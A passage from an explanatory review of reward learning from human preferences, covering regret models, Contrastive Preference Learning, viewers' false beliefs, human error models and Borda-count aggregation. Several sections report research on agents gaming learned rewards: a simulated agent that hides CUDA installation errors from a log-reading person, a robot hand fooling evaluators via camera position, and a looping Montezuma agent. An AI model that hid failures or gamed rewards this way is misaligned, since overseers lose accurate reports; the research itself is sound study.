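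In 1,080 runs on small grids, Knox and colleagues compared two ways of using the learned numbers. One treated them as a reward and planned ahead. The other took the action with the highest number in each state, which is the correct use of an advantage and does not depend on the zero point. The results differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which method would do better from whether the most rewarding loop on the map had a positive or negative total reward.

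Adding steps after the end of a run, with their reward fixed at 0, moved the numbers for the best actions closer to 0 but did not remove the error completely. Knox and colleagues warn that a bias towards or against ending the run often remains. A program that followed the regret model exactly made all the choices in these simulations, so the results offer a possible explanation of why the standard approach works as well as it does, but they don't test that explanation on people.

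The argument also offers a different interpretation of how developers train language models, without changing the code. If labellers choose by regret, their preference for a clarifying question already accounts for how it will improve the next answer. The score is then an advantage, and picking the reply with the highest score is correct, even though standard training treats each reply as its own episode and so seems to give the question no credit for that improvement.

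This depends on labellers thinking ahead to the rest of the conversation, and the delivery experiment is very indirect evidence that they do. The interpretation would also matter in practice if developers wanted to add up scores over a whole conversation. They would then need an actual reward, and the method Knox and colleagues proposed for learning one from regret is hard to apply to a system as complex as a language model.

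### Learning a policy without a reward model

If people's choices reveal advantages, a program may not need a reward model. Hejna, Rafailov, Knox and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into *Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL), a method that trains the policy directly on the choices.

The derivation uses a common variant of reinforcement learning in which the agent gets a bonus for keeping its actions varied. A number α sets the size of the bonus. The best policy in this variant chooses at random, and the probability of each action depends on its advantage:

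$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{A(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here A(s, a) is the advantage of action a. Since the regret model needs only the sum of the advantages in each clip, the policy's own log-probabilities can take their place. Leaving out discounting, the preference model for clips 1 and 2 becomes

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\left[\sum_t \log \pi(a_t^1 \mid s_t^1) \;-\; \sum_t \log \pi(a_t^2 \mid s_t^2)\right]}}$$

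Suppose that α is 1 and each clip has two steps. The policy gives the actions in clip 1 probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, whose product is 0.2, and those in clip 2 probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, whose product is 0.02. The predicted probability that a person picks clip 1 is then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.02), or about 0.91. Training with the usual cross-entropy loss makes the actions in preferred clips more likely and those in rejected clips less likely. This produces the finished policy directly, so there is no reward to maximise afterwards. The zero point is also no longer arbitrary, because the probabilities of all the actions in a state have to add up to 1.

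Hejna and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation, a popular way of training language models without a separate reward model, is a special case of CPL in which each clip has one step and both clips start from the same state, as with two replies to the same prompt.

With limited data, many policies fit people's choices equally well, including some that favour actions no clip contains. Hejna and colleagues therefore give the rejected clip less weight in the formula, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded actions. In most experiments, they also trained the policy to imitate the recordings beforehand.

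CPL was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using clips from policies that succeeded about half the time. The main baseline learned a reward from the same choices and then trained a policy with Implicit Q-Learning. When the policy received object positions and each clip appeared in only one comparison, CPL did better than earlier methods on five of the six tasks. When the policy received camera images, CPL and the main baseline performed about equally well on most tasks. CPL took 10.2 hours to train on images, compared with 16.5 for the baseline, and had 2.1 million parameters, compared with 9.6 million.

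These results show that CPL is a simple and efficient algorithm. But a program labelled the clips, using regret estimated from an expert agent, so the results don't show that people choose by regret. The labels did not obviously handicap the rival method. Hejna and colleagues point out that this method was effectively learning advantages and using them as a reward, which should make its task easier.

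They also used the human choices that Preference Transformer was trained on for the walking and hopping tasks. Each dataset had only 100 or 500 choices, so they first trained a network to predict choices between whole clips and used its predictions as additional labels. The table gives the scores, where 100 matches an expert.

| | Partial-return reward | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
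| hopper-medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |

CPL's clearest win is on hopper-medium-expert, where agents can do well with almost any reward, so this is weak evidence of how the labeller chose. Its worst result is on walker2d-medium-replay. Hejna and colleagues suggest that these choices may not follow the regret model. They learned from the Preference Transformer team that one person had made the choices using rules planned in advance. Their explanation is plausible, but the scores cannot confirm it, because the methods differ in much more than their preference model. It would be more direct to compare how well regret and partial return predict the choices themselves, as the delivery study did.

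### Which future does the viewer imagine?

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses CPL and its regret-based preference model as a starting point for learning safe behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites the delivery study as a reason to have its simulated people compare whole runs instead of short clips. Regret and partial return give the same answer when two runs in a deterministic task start in the same state and both continue to the end, because their start values cancel and nothing follows either run. But comparing whole runs makes it harder to work out which steps deserved the credit.

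Other researchers agree that people look beyond the clip but disagree about what people expect to happen next. The 2022 regret model assumes they expect the agent to behave perfectly after each action. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes they expect it to go on behaving as it has so far. Suppose a robot arm picks up a cup correctly but nearly always drops it later. In the 2022 model, the pick-up has no regret, because a perfect robot could carry on from there. In the 2025 model, it does have regret, because this robot will probably drop the cup.

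Cho and colleagues present this as a correction to CPL, which they say confuses regret with advantage. But under the 2022 definition, regret is the advantage with its sign reversed, so the real disagreement is about which future behavior to include when scoring a clip. Their method requires knowing which policy produced each clip. They report significant improvements on simulated robot-control tasks.

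*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar score to the reasoning steps of language models. A half-finished solution to a maths problem has not earned any reward yet, but a reader can still judge whether it is likely to lead to the right answer and whether another step would have been better. The paper draws on psychological research showing that people imagine future outcomes and compare what happened with what might have happened. Its method consistently improved results on tests of mathematical reasoning and on datasets of human preferences, which is indirect evidence about how people judge the steps.

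Another group of models scores a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is its partial return plus the value a person expects to follow. These models leave out the value of the state where the clip starts. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a model of this kind. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) also use one in *SP3O*, and base the expected value on the policy that the person is watching. They object to regret because a viewer may not know the best policy, but can more easily guess how the behaviour they are watching will continue.

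In the delivery data, the fitted weight on the start value was about half, which falls between the full weight that regret gives it and the zero weight that bootstrapped return gives it. Knox and colleagues tested a model without the start value, and the regret model did as well or better at learning a reward from the human choices at every sample size. But their model without the start value still assumed perfect driving after the clip. Researchers could test whether viewers imagine a perfect driver or the one they have been watching by showing them clips of a driver who keeps making the same mistake. If viewers imagine the driver they have been watching, they should mark down a good move that leads to another chance to make that mistake.

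## What happens when people hold false beliefs about the world?

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, use the example of a robot on a grid to ask what a program should learn from a viewer who is wrong about what happens at the grid's edge. The robot is looking for treasure and loses a point with every move. One clip shows it stepping left, away from the treasure. Whether a viewer likes this clip depends on what they think happens at the left edge. If they think the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, they will see left as the shorter way. A viewer who thinks there is a wall will see the robot heading for a dead end.

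A smaller version with made-up numbers shows the problem. The robot starts on the second of six squares in a row, and the treasure is on the last. Clip A shows the robot moving one step left, and clip B shows it moving two steps right. In reality the row ends in a wall. The value of a clip's final square is minus the number of moves the viewer thinks the robot still needs to reach the treasure.

| | Partial return | End value (wall) | End value (wraps round) | Total (wall) | Total (wraps round) |
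|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A: one step left | −1 | −5 | −1 | −6 | −2 |
| Clip B: two steps right | −2 | −2 | −2 | −4 | −4 |

Both viewers want the robot to reach the treasure quickly, but the one who knows about the wall prefers clip B, while the one who believes the row wraps round prefers clip A.

The standard model counts only the moves shown, so it predicts a preference for clip A whatever the viewer believes. The regret model can explain either choice, but only by assuming that viewers can recognise good decisions, an assumption Knox and colleagues acknowledge. If a program that learns with this model has information about the wall, it will assume that the viewer has it too. If the viewer keeps choosing the step left, the program can only fit those choices by placing a large reward at the left end. The viewer's false belief therefore leads the program to learn the wrong goal, and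 the robot heads for the wall.

Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the viewer's own estimate of what will follow:

$$S(A) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V_h(s_T)$$

Here s_T is the state in which the clip ends, and V_h is the total reward the viewer expects from there, whether or not that expectation is correct. The program fits both r and V_h to the choices with the usual logistic function and loss, then trains the robot on r alone. If the viewer thinks the row wraps round, the fitted V_h is high at the left edge, and r still describes someone who wants the treasure.

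The fit can separate the rewards from V_h because V_h enters the score only at the end of the clip. When two clips end in the same state, their V_h terms cancel, and the choice between them depends only on the rewards within the clips.

### The alignment theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove from two axioms that this separation works in principle. One axiom concerns what the person ultimately wants. Under this axiom, there is a reward function such that the person, choosing between gambles over endless futures, always prefers the one with the higher expected total reward.

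The other axiom connects those wants to clips. The person has beliefs, which may be false, about how the world works and what the robot will do in it. They prefer clip A to clip B exactly when they would prefer the endless future that begins with A and continues as they expect over the one that begins with B and does the same.

Given these axioms, the alignment theorem makes two statements. First, there is a pair (r, V_h) that reproduces the person's preferences between clips:

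$$A \succeq B \iff \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V_h(s_T) \;\geq\; \sum_{t=0}^{T'-1} r(s'_t, a'_t) + V_h(s'_{T'})$$

where the primes mark the states and actions of clip B. Second, in every pair that does this, r also reproduces the person's preferences between any two gambles F and G over endless futures:

$$F \succeq G \iff \lim_{\gamma \to 1} \left( \mathbb{E}_F\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_G\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \right) \geq 0$$

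The discount factor γ keeps the infinite sums finite, and taking the limit removes its effect. A program that finds any pair fitting the clips has therefore found the person's goals.

To prove the first statement, Marklund and Van Roy subtract the average reward per step in the imagined future from the person's true reward at every step. The differences have a finite sum even over an endless future. This sum has one part for the steps in the clip and another for everything afterwards. The second part depends only on the clip's last state and can serve as V_h.

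For the second statement, they show that two rewards with different goals cannot both fit the person's preferences. Suppose two candidate rewards both assign 1 to the best action and 0 to the worst, but the first assigns 0.6 to a third action and the second assigns 0.5. Compare a clip that repeats the third action 100 times with a clip that contains the best action 55 times and the worst 45 times, both ending in the same state. Under the first candidate, the repeated action has the higher total, 60 to 55. Under the second, the mixture does, 55 to 50. The person's preference between the clips therefore rules out one candidate. Any reward that fits all such preferences is the true one, up to its scale and a constant added to each step. The constant can cause problems when runs can end early, as it did in the delivery-van task, but it makes no difference when runs never end.

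### What has to be true of the viewer

The theorem depends heavily on the condition that, in the imagined future, the long-run share of time spent in each state is the same from every starting state. The average reward is then the same for every clip, so subtracting it favours none of them.

Suppose instead that a viewer thinks a robot that falls off a table stays broken forever. A clip that ends in a fall then leads to a lower average reward than other clips. The difference in total reward grows without limit, so no finite V_h can represent it. Chess meets the condition if every finished game leads to a new one, but not if "won" and "lost" are separate states that last forever.

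The proof also uses comparisons between clips made of any sequence of states and actions, including sequences the real world can't produce, such as a robot jumping between distant squares. It requires the viewer to keep the same beliefs about the world throughout. A real viewer who expects the grid to wrap round and then sees the robot bump into the left wall would probably stop expecting it. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling such changes in belief as an extension.

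Finally, the viewer has to choose by bootstrapped return. If they choose by partial return instead, learning still works, because partial return is the special case in which V_h is zero everywhere. But if they choose by regret and have false beliefs, learning with bootstrapped return fails too, as Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge. Such a viewer approves of a step left at the left edge because of where they think it leads, even when the clip shows the robot hitting the wall, so the fitted r rewards hitting the wall. The delivery study can't show how common such viewers are, because its participants were taught how the map worked.

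### Simulated viewers and real ones

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated viewers of a five-by-five grid. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, and both expected it to make progress on 90% of its moves. One knew that the grid had walls, while the other thought it wrapped around and so valued all the corners highly. Each viewer compared pairs of short random clips. The method recovered nearly the same reward from both, even though their choices differed.

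Reducing the typical error in a square's reward to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, took about 15,000 comparisons when no pair of clips ended on the same square. That is about eight times as many as the delivery study collected from people, even though that study's grid had four times as many squares.

Learning slowed considerably when Marklund and Van Roy multiplied one viewer's V_h by 2, 4 or 8, probably because the choices then depended mostly on where the clips ended and revealed little about the rewards. Showing only pairs of clips that ended on the same square sped up learning, especially when V_h was large. That is easy to arrange on a grid, but two clips of a walking robot will hardly ever end in exactly the same position.

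A program made all these choices by following the bootstrapped-return formula, so the simulations can't show that people choose this way. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later ran experiments with people on three other preference models, they left bootstrapped return to future work.

Some evidence from people suggests that beliefs affect choices, though it concerns beliefs about the robot rather than the world. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. Both clips in each pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, some participants watched a video of the car driving well, and others watched it drift across lanes and crash. After the researchers excluded inattentive participants, each group had 46 people.

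Participants who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more strongly than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that had watched no video. The analysis included only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. Participants who saw the crash also wrote less favourably about the car's own skills, so greater nervousness about driving may not fully explain their preferences.

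Dandekar and colleagues draw a different lesson than Marklund and Van Roy do. They want viewers to have accurate beliefs about what the robot can do, so that these beliefs can usefully shape the policy. In their simulations, an agent had to cross a grid with cliffs, and some of its moves went astray at random. When half the moves could go astray, the agent earned −7.4 on average if the simulated labeller knew this and −8.5 if the labeller expected perfect control. A labeller who expects perfect control recommends the short path along the cliff, where a stray move can send the agent over the edge. But when only one move in ten could go astray, the agent did better with the labeller who expected perfect control (3.1 against 1.5).

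### Means mistaken for ends

Most systems have no V_h to represent what viewers expect, so the reward they learn includes those expectations. This is a problem even when the expectations are correct. In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a person comparing clips of chess games often prefers the one in which the opponent loses their queen, but only because the capture makes a win more likely. A program that assumes people compare clips by partial return can't account for the likely win, so it learns that capturing queens is good in itself. It might then pass up a checkmate to keep taking pieces.

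*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, which Marklund and Van Roy wrote with Alex Infanger in 2025, describes a simple world in which rewarding an agent for progress leads to the worst possible result. Such a reward might seem fairly harmless, or even helpful, because it guides the agent along the route a person would take.

The world has three states. The agent is usually in a common state with a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches a halfway state, which has a reward of −1. From there it can stay put or move on to the goal, which has a large reward M. After the goal, it returns to the common state. The best policy always moves on from the halfway state, while the worst stays there forever and earns −1 per step.

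Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. The best policy earns about 0.97 per step, because the agent spends most of its time waiting in the common state. Suppose also that the learned reward is correct except that it gives the halfway state 5 instead of −1, because people were pleased to see the agent getting close. Staying halfway earns 5 learned points per step and moving on earns only about 1, so the agent stays and earns a true reward of −1 per step. With these numbers, any learned reward above about 1 for the halfway state would have the same effect, even though the goal is worth 100.

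The general result applies to learned rewards that mix the true reward with the value of each state. Any share of value, however small, leaves the agent with −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough. In the example, a 3% share is enough.

The paper also shows how such a reward can arise from people's choices. Suppose people choose by bootstrapped return, and each pair of clips shows two different single moves from the same state. A program that assumes partial return and whose reward depends only on the state then learns the value of every state and treats it as the reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

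The 2023 follow-up to the delivery study showed that mistaking exact advantages for a reward does no such harm. In the three-state world, staying in the halfway state has a negative advantage because it wastes a step, even though the state itself has a high value. Advantages belong to actions, so a reward that depends only on the state cannot make this distinction.

A similar failure occurred in practice when Borja Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key. Under the learned reward, the agent got credit for reaching the top of the ladder, and it stayed there indefinitely.

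The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients in treatment often practice resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. Suppose the system learns its reward from comparisons of therapy transcripts and gets credit for each short success. Once a patient is cured and leaves, the system gets no more credit, so it could score best by repeating the one-minute exercise forever.

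In all these cases, the agent can reach the real goal only once or rarely, but can return to a promising intermediate state any number of times. The theorem covers only the three-state world, and according to the paper, real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. How often the problem is severe in larger systems is therefore an empirical question.

### When the viewer sees only part of what happened

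A separate V_h can account for false beliefs about what comes after a clip, but not false beliefs about what happened during it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person who sees only some of the agent's behaviour and has to guess the rest. The person considers every course of events that could have produced what they saw, averages the returns weighted by how likely they think each one is, and chooses by that average. A program that assumes the person saw everything then learns how good the agent's behaviour looks to them, and trains the agent to maximise that.

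In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for running calculations on a graphics card. The person sees only a log. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can use a command that hides error messages, but a hidden failure subtracts 1 more point because the person dislikes not being told. The CUDA installation succeeds half the time.

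If the log ends after the drivers, either the agent stopped there or it hid a failure. A person who thinks the two are equally likely scores this log at −2, the average of 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. A failure that appears in the log scores −4, so hiding a failure raises the score by 2 points. The averages for the three policies are as follows.

| | True return | Return as it looks to the person |
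|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The best policy logs its errors, but a policy that hides them looks better to the person comparing the two. When Lang and colleagues trained a reward model on simulated choices of this kind, the resulting policy hid its errors. With these rewards, logging errors would look better only if the person thought a hidden failure was more than 83% likely.

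Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that a policy looks better than the truly best one because the person overestimates it more. Too much suspicion can cause the opposite problem. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers. But a person who is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure will score stopping at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA and logging the errors averages −2.5, so the agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the policy gives up true reward to avoid being underestimated.

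Lang and colleagues prove that deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only two ways to go wrong in their model, as long as the same events always produce the same log. If a policy looks best but isn't, and the policy that is best doesn't look best, the first policy must show at least one of the two.

### Modelling what the viewer believes

If the program were given what the person believed on seeing each log, it could account for those beliefs when fitting the reward. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases, and in three the agent learned the best policy. In the fourth, the CUDA example with even odds, it still hid its errors. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so the person's choices can't determine separate rewards for success with and without hidden errors. A reward that strongly favours success with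 hidden errors fits those choices just as well as the true reward.

This approach also requires a probability for every possible course of events, which nobody could write down for a realistic task. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest describing a person's beliefs by their judgements about features, which are general properties of the behaviour, such as whether the robot grasped the ball. The program then calculates the person's score for a clip by multiplying how strongly they believe each feature is present by how much they like it, and adding the results.

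In one example from 2017, a simulated robot hand was supposed to learn to grasp a ball. Evaluators sometimes thought it had succeeded when it was only positioned between the ball and the camera. Ordinary training rewarded that position. If the training had accounted for the evaluators' belief that they were seeing a grasp, it could have rewarded grasping instead.

Nobody has a complete list of the features a person uses, so Lang and Forré work out when a richer set of features can replace it. They propose taking such features from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this. The problem also arises when people can see everything but can't judge it. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which people with limited time or expertise evaluated a language model's answers and programs and came to believe its work was better than it was.

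## Are people's errors random, and do people want the same things?

A viewer with a false belief about a grid will keep making the same mistake. The standard preference model does not account for this because it treats all errors as random. It also fits one reward to everybody, as if they all wanted the same things. Studies of people contradict both assumptions. Random errors mainly mean that a program needs more answers, but systematic errors and differences between people can lead it to the wrong reward however many answers it collects.

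### Where the logistic rule comes from

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person's impression of a thing varies from moment to moment around a stable value. When comparing two things, the person chooses the one that makes the better impression at that moment. If each impression follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the stable values differ by 1, the person chooses the thing with the higher value 76% of the time. For the same gap, the Bradley-Terry model gives 73%.

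Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, took a different route in 1959. Luce's choice axiom implies that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. Each option then has a positive desirability, and the probability of choosing it is its share of the total. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, explain how this became the usual model in robotics. If desirability grows exponentially with reward R, a step named after the psychologist Roger Shepard, the probability of choosing option o is

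$$P(o) = \frac{e^{R(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{R(o')}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula when there are only two options. Roboticists also apply it to a choice among all the paths a person or robot could take.

The rule also has a more recent justification. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), it follows from the principle of maximum entropy, which roughly means adding as few assumptions as possible to what we already know. This makes the rule a reasonable default, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

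The rule makes testable predictions. The error rate should depend only on the gap in reward, preferences should never form a cycle, and a new option should take choices from all the existing ones in proportion to how often each was chosen before.

### Checking the rule against people

In the delivery-van study, 35 of the 85 people who had passed the quiz preferred hitting a sheep at least once, a mistake of roughly 40 points or more. If a one-point gap leads people to pick the better clip 60% of the time, the logistic rule predicts a 40-point mistake about once in ten million choices. Lapses of attention evidently don't become rarer as quickly as the rule predicts when the gap in points grows.

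Other errors are systematic. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A program that expects random errors could conclude that they wanted to land short of the pad. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues more generally that if a model can't explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, we can't use it to infer the right reward from behaviour alone.

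In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that models of people should be personal, contextual and dynamic. An expert can judge things that a novice can't, a doctor may check an AI's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant, and people's energy and knowledge change as they work. If so, the same gap in reward will produce different error rates in different people, and in the same person at different times. Their position paper mostly poses research questions and presents no new data. They concede that researchers use simple models mainly because these make learning tractable, and that realistic models will probably make it harder.

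The flat-hunter's cycle came from looking at a different attribute each time, but a single fixed rule can produce a cycle too. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, cite an observation that Kenneth May made in 1954. Suppose a viewer prefers whichever robot is better on two of three features:

| | Position | Speed | Stability |
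|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | best | middle | worst |
| Robot B | middle | worst | best |
| Robot C | worst | best | middle |

A beats B on position and speed, B beats C on position and stability, and C beats A on speed and stability. The viewer follows a clear rule without error, yet no set of scores can reproduce these choices.

Bobu and colleagues tested the prediction about new options. Suppose two equally good paths lead around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The rule gives each a probability of 0.5. If two near-copies of the right-hand path are added, the rule gives each of the four paths 0.25. This halves the chance of going left, although the traveller still faces much the same choice between left and right.

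In their online study, 19 of 40 people chose the left path when there was one good path on each side. Another 37 people had one good path on the left and three on the right. Based on the first group's choices, the standard rule predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did. The researchers' own model, LESS, gives a path less weight the more similar paths there are. It predicted 47.5%, which was statistically compatible with the result. The study was small and the task simple.

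This failure has little direct effect on comparisons between two clips, because there is no third option. It matters more when a program learns from demonstrations and treats each one as a choice among all possible movements. The program then learns too little from demonstrations that resemble many other possible movements and too much from unusual ones.

### Which errors do the most damage?

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared how different errors affect learning by starting with a perfect scripted teacher and changing one thing at a time.

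| Teacher | What it does |
|---|---|
| Stochastic | chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is |
| Skip | declines to answer when neither clip earns much reward |
| Equal | calls a tie when the clips are close |
| Myopic | gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one |

In the 50-step clips of the walking tasks, the myopic teacher gives the first step less than 1% of the weight it gives the last.

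Lee and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms, PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms learned fairly efficiently from the perfect, skip and equal teachers but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistake teachers, which sometimes give wrong answers. On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, skips and ties were even more useful than perfect answers. This may be because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips exaggerates the difference between them. Lee and colleagues draw no separate conclusion about the myopic teacher.

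The stochastic teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the learner had the right formula. It still struggled, presumably because it had too few answers for the errors to average out. Lee and colleagues also tried Christiano and colleagues' allowance for answers chosen at random, using the mistake teacher on a walking task, but the gains were marginal.

Lindner and El-Assady call B-Pref a promising step but object that the errors it simulates are not based on research on cognitive biases or on human data. The benchmark therefore shows which errors would matter if people made them. Short-sightedness is the only systematic error it includes, so it leaves out others such as the Lunar Lander players' trouble with gravity.

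### How wrong can the model of the person be?

No model of people will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a small mistake in the model can cause a large one in the learned reward. Hong and colleagues studied this question for rewards learned from demonstrations, not comparisons, and gave two answers.

In the worst case, a tiny error in the model of a person can make the inferred reward very wrong. Hong and colleagues prove that for any task with continuous actions, any model and any set of recorded actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, in every situation and under every reward, but whose true reward is very far from the one the program infers. In their proof, this person has odd habits at exactly the recorded actions. For example, someone might be unusually fond of pushing a joystick to 0.4137 but not to 0.4136 or 0.4138. The habit hardly changes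 their behaviour overall, but if 0.4137 is the only action the program recorded, the habit affects all the evidence. Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice.

Their milder result rules out such habits:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\,\tilde{\pi}(\cdot \mid s)\big) \right]$$

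θ* stands for the numbers that define the true reward, and θ̃ for the inferred ones. The right-hand side measures how far the model's action probabilities π̃ are from the person's probabilities π*, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c describes how sharply the probability of the observed actions depends on the reward. Because the left-hand side is a squared distance, cutting the model's error to a quarter halves the guaranteed limit on the typical distance between the two rewards.

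The bound requires behaviour to change smoothly with the reward (the technical condition is strong log-concavity). Roughly, if raising the reward for something makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where this condition fails, and warn that relying on the bound in such a case could produce catastrophically bad inferences.

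They tested the result with simulated short-sightedness and overconfidence, and then with the Lunar Lander recordings. The program's model of the player started as a near-perfect pilot and moved step by step towards an imitation of the ten real players. The inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate as the model changed, with no sudden failures. This is encouraging, but the program had to infer only one number, and the experiments do not cover clip comparisons or neural reward models with many thousands of parameters.

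### What response times add

The standard model infers the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose, which takes many answers. The time a person takes to answer can reveal that strength with fewer answers.

Psychologists' drift-diffusion model treats a decision as a running tally. The tally drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the gap in reward, with random noise on top, and the person answers when it reaches an upper or a lower limit. If one ignores the times, as *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. With limits at 1 and −1 and a noise level of 1, a gap of μ gives

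$$P(\text{better option}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\mu}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{\tanh \mu}{\mu}$$

For a gap of 2, the person picks the better option 98.2% of the time and takes 0.48 units of time on average. For a gap of 4, they pick it 99.97% of the time and take 0.25 units on average. The average time drops by about half, but someone who saw only the choices would need a hundred or more answers to tell the two gaps apart.

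Researchers can often get response times without collecting extra data. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that even experiments not designed to study response times have time stamps that researchers can use to recover them. These times are messy, though, because some people are slower than others and some clips take longer to understand.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares response times only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one person. It sorts the answers in each group from fastest to slowest and fits a reward in which faster choices have larger gaps between the two options. In tests with simulated response times, it matched the standard model with 61% to 83% of the data. Shuffling the times removed the advantage, so it did come from the times. Real people's times may be less informative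 than simulated ones.

Ranking each person's choices separately can show that Ann cares more about one choice than another, but not whether she cares more than Bob does.

### When a majority cares a little and a minority cares a lot

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example where that gap matters. A company trains a chatbot to advise American students on college admissions and asks users which replies they prefer. Some replies mention the Pell Grant, a subsidy for students from low-income families. Most users are well off and would rather read about something else. With made-up numbers, the value of each reply might be as follows.

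| | Share of users | Reply without the grant | Reply with the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income students | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| Lower-income students | 20% | 0 | 10 |
| Average | | 0.8 | 2 |

Mentioning the grant is better on average, but 80% of the answers are for the reply that leaves it out. The standard fit therefore gives that reply a reward 1.39 higher, the natural logarithm of 80/20. The result would be the same if the grant were worth 1,000 to the poorer students, because each would still click only once.

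Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned reward ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option wins against the others. With more than two options, this ranking can differ from majority rule. If people see all pairs equally often, fitting adjusts each option's reward until its average predicted win rate equals its real one. The formula gives options with higher rewards higher predicted win rates, so ranking options by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

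Suppose the chatbot can leave the grant out (A), give it one line (B) or give it a full page (C). This time, 60% of users prefer A to B and B to C, while 40% prefer B to C and C to A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no mention | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: one line | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C: full page | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although most users prefer A to B. That may be a good compromise, but B wins only because it beats C every time. If the developers had left C out of the data, A would have won.

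Users could also exploit this. If the majority pretended to prefer the full page to the single line, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. This is a well-known weakness of Borda count in elections. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators did change their answers when they believed the answers would train a system.

The same analysis shows when random errors are harmless. If the hidden part of people's judgement is noise with the same distribution for every option, as in Thurstone's model, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. The two rankings can differ when hidden differences affect some options more than others, as with the grant. In general, no method can recover the average value from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues do not think averaging is always better, since it could let a small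 group with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

### Learning a range of scores

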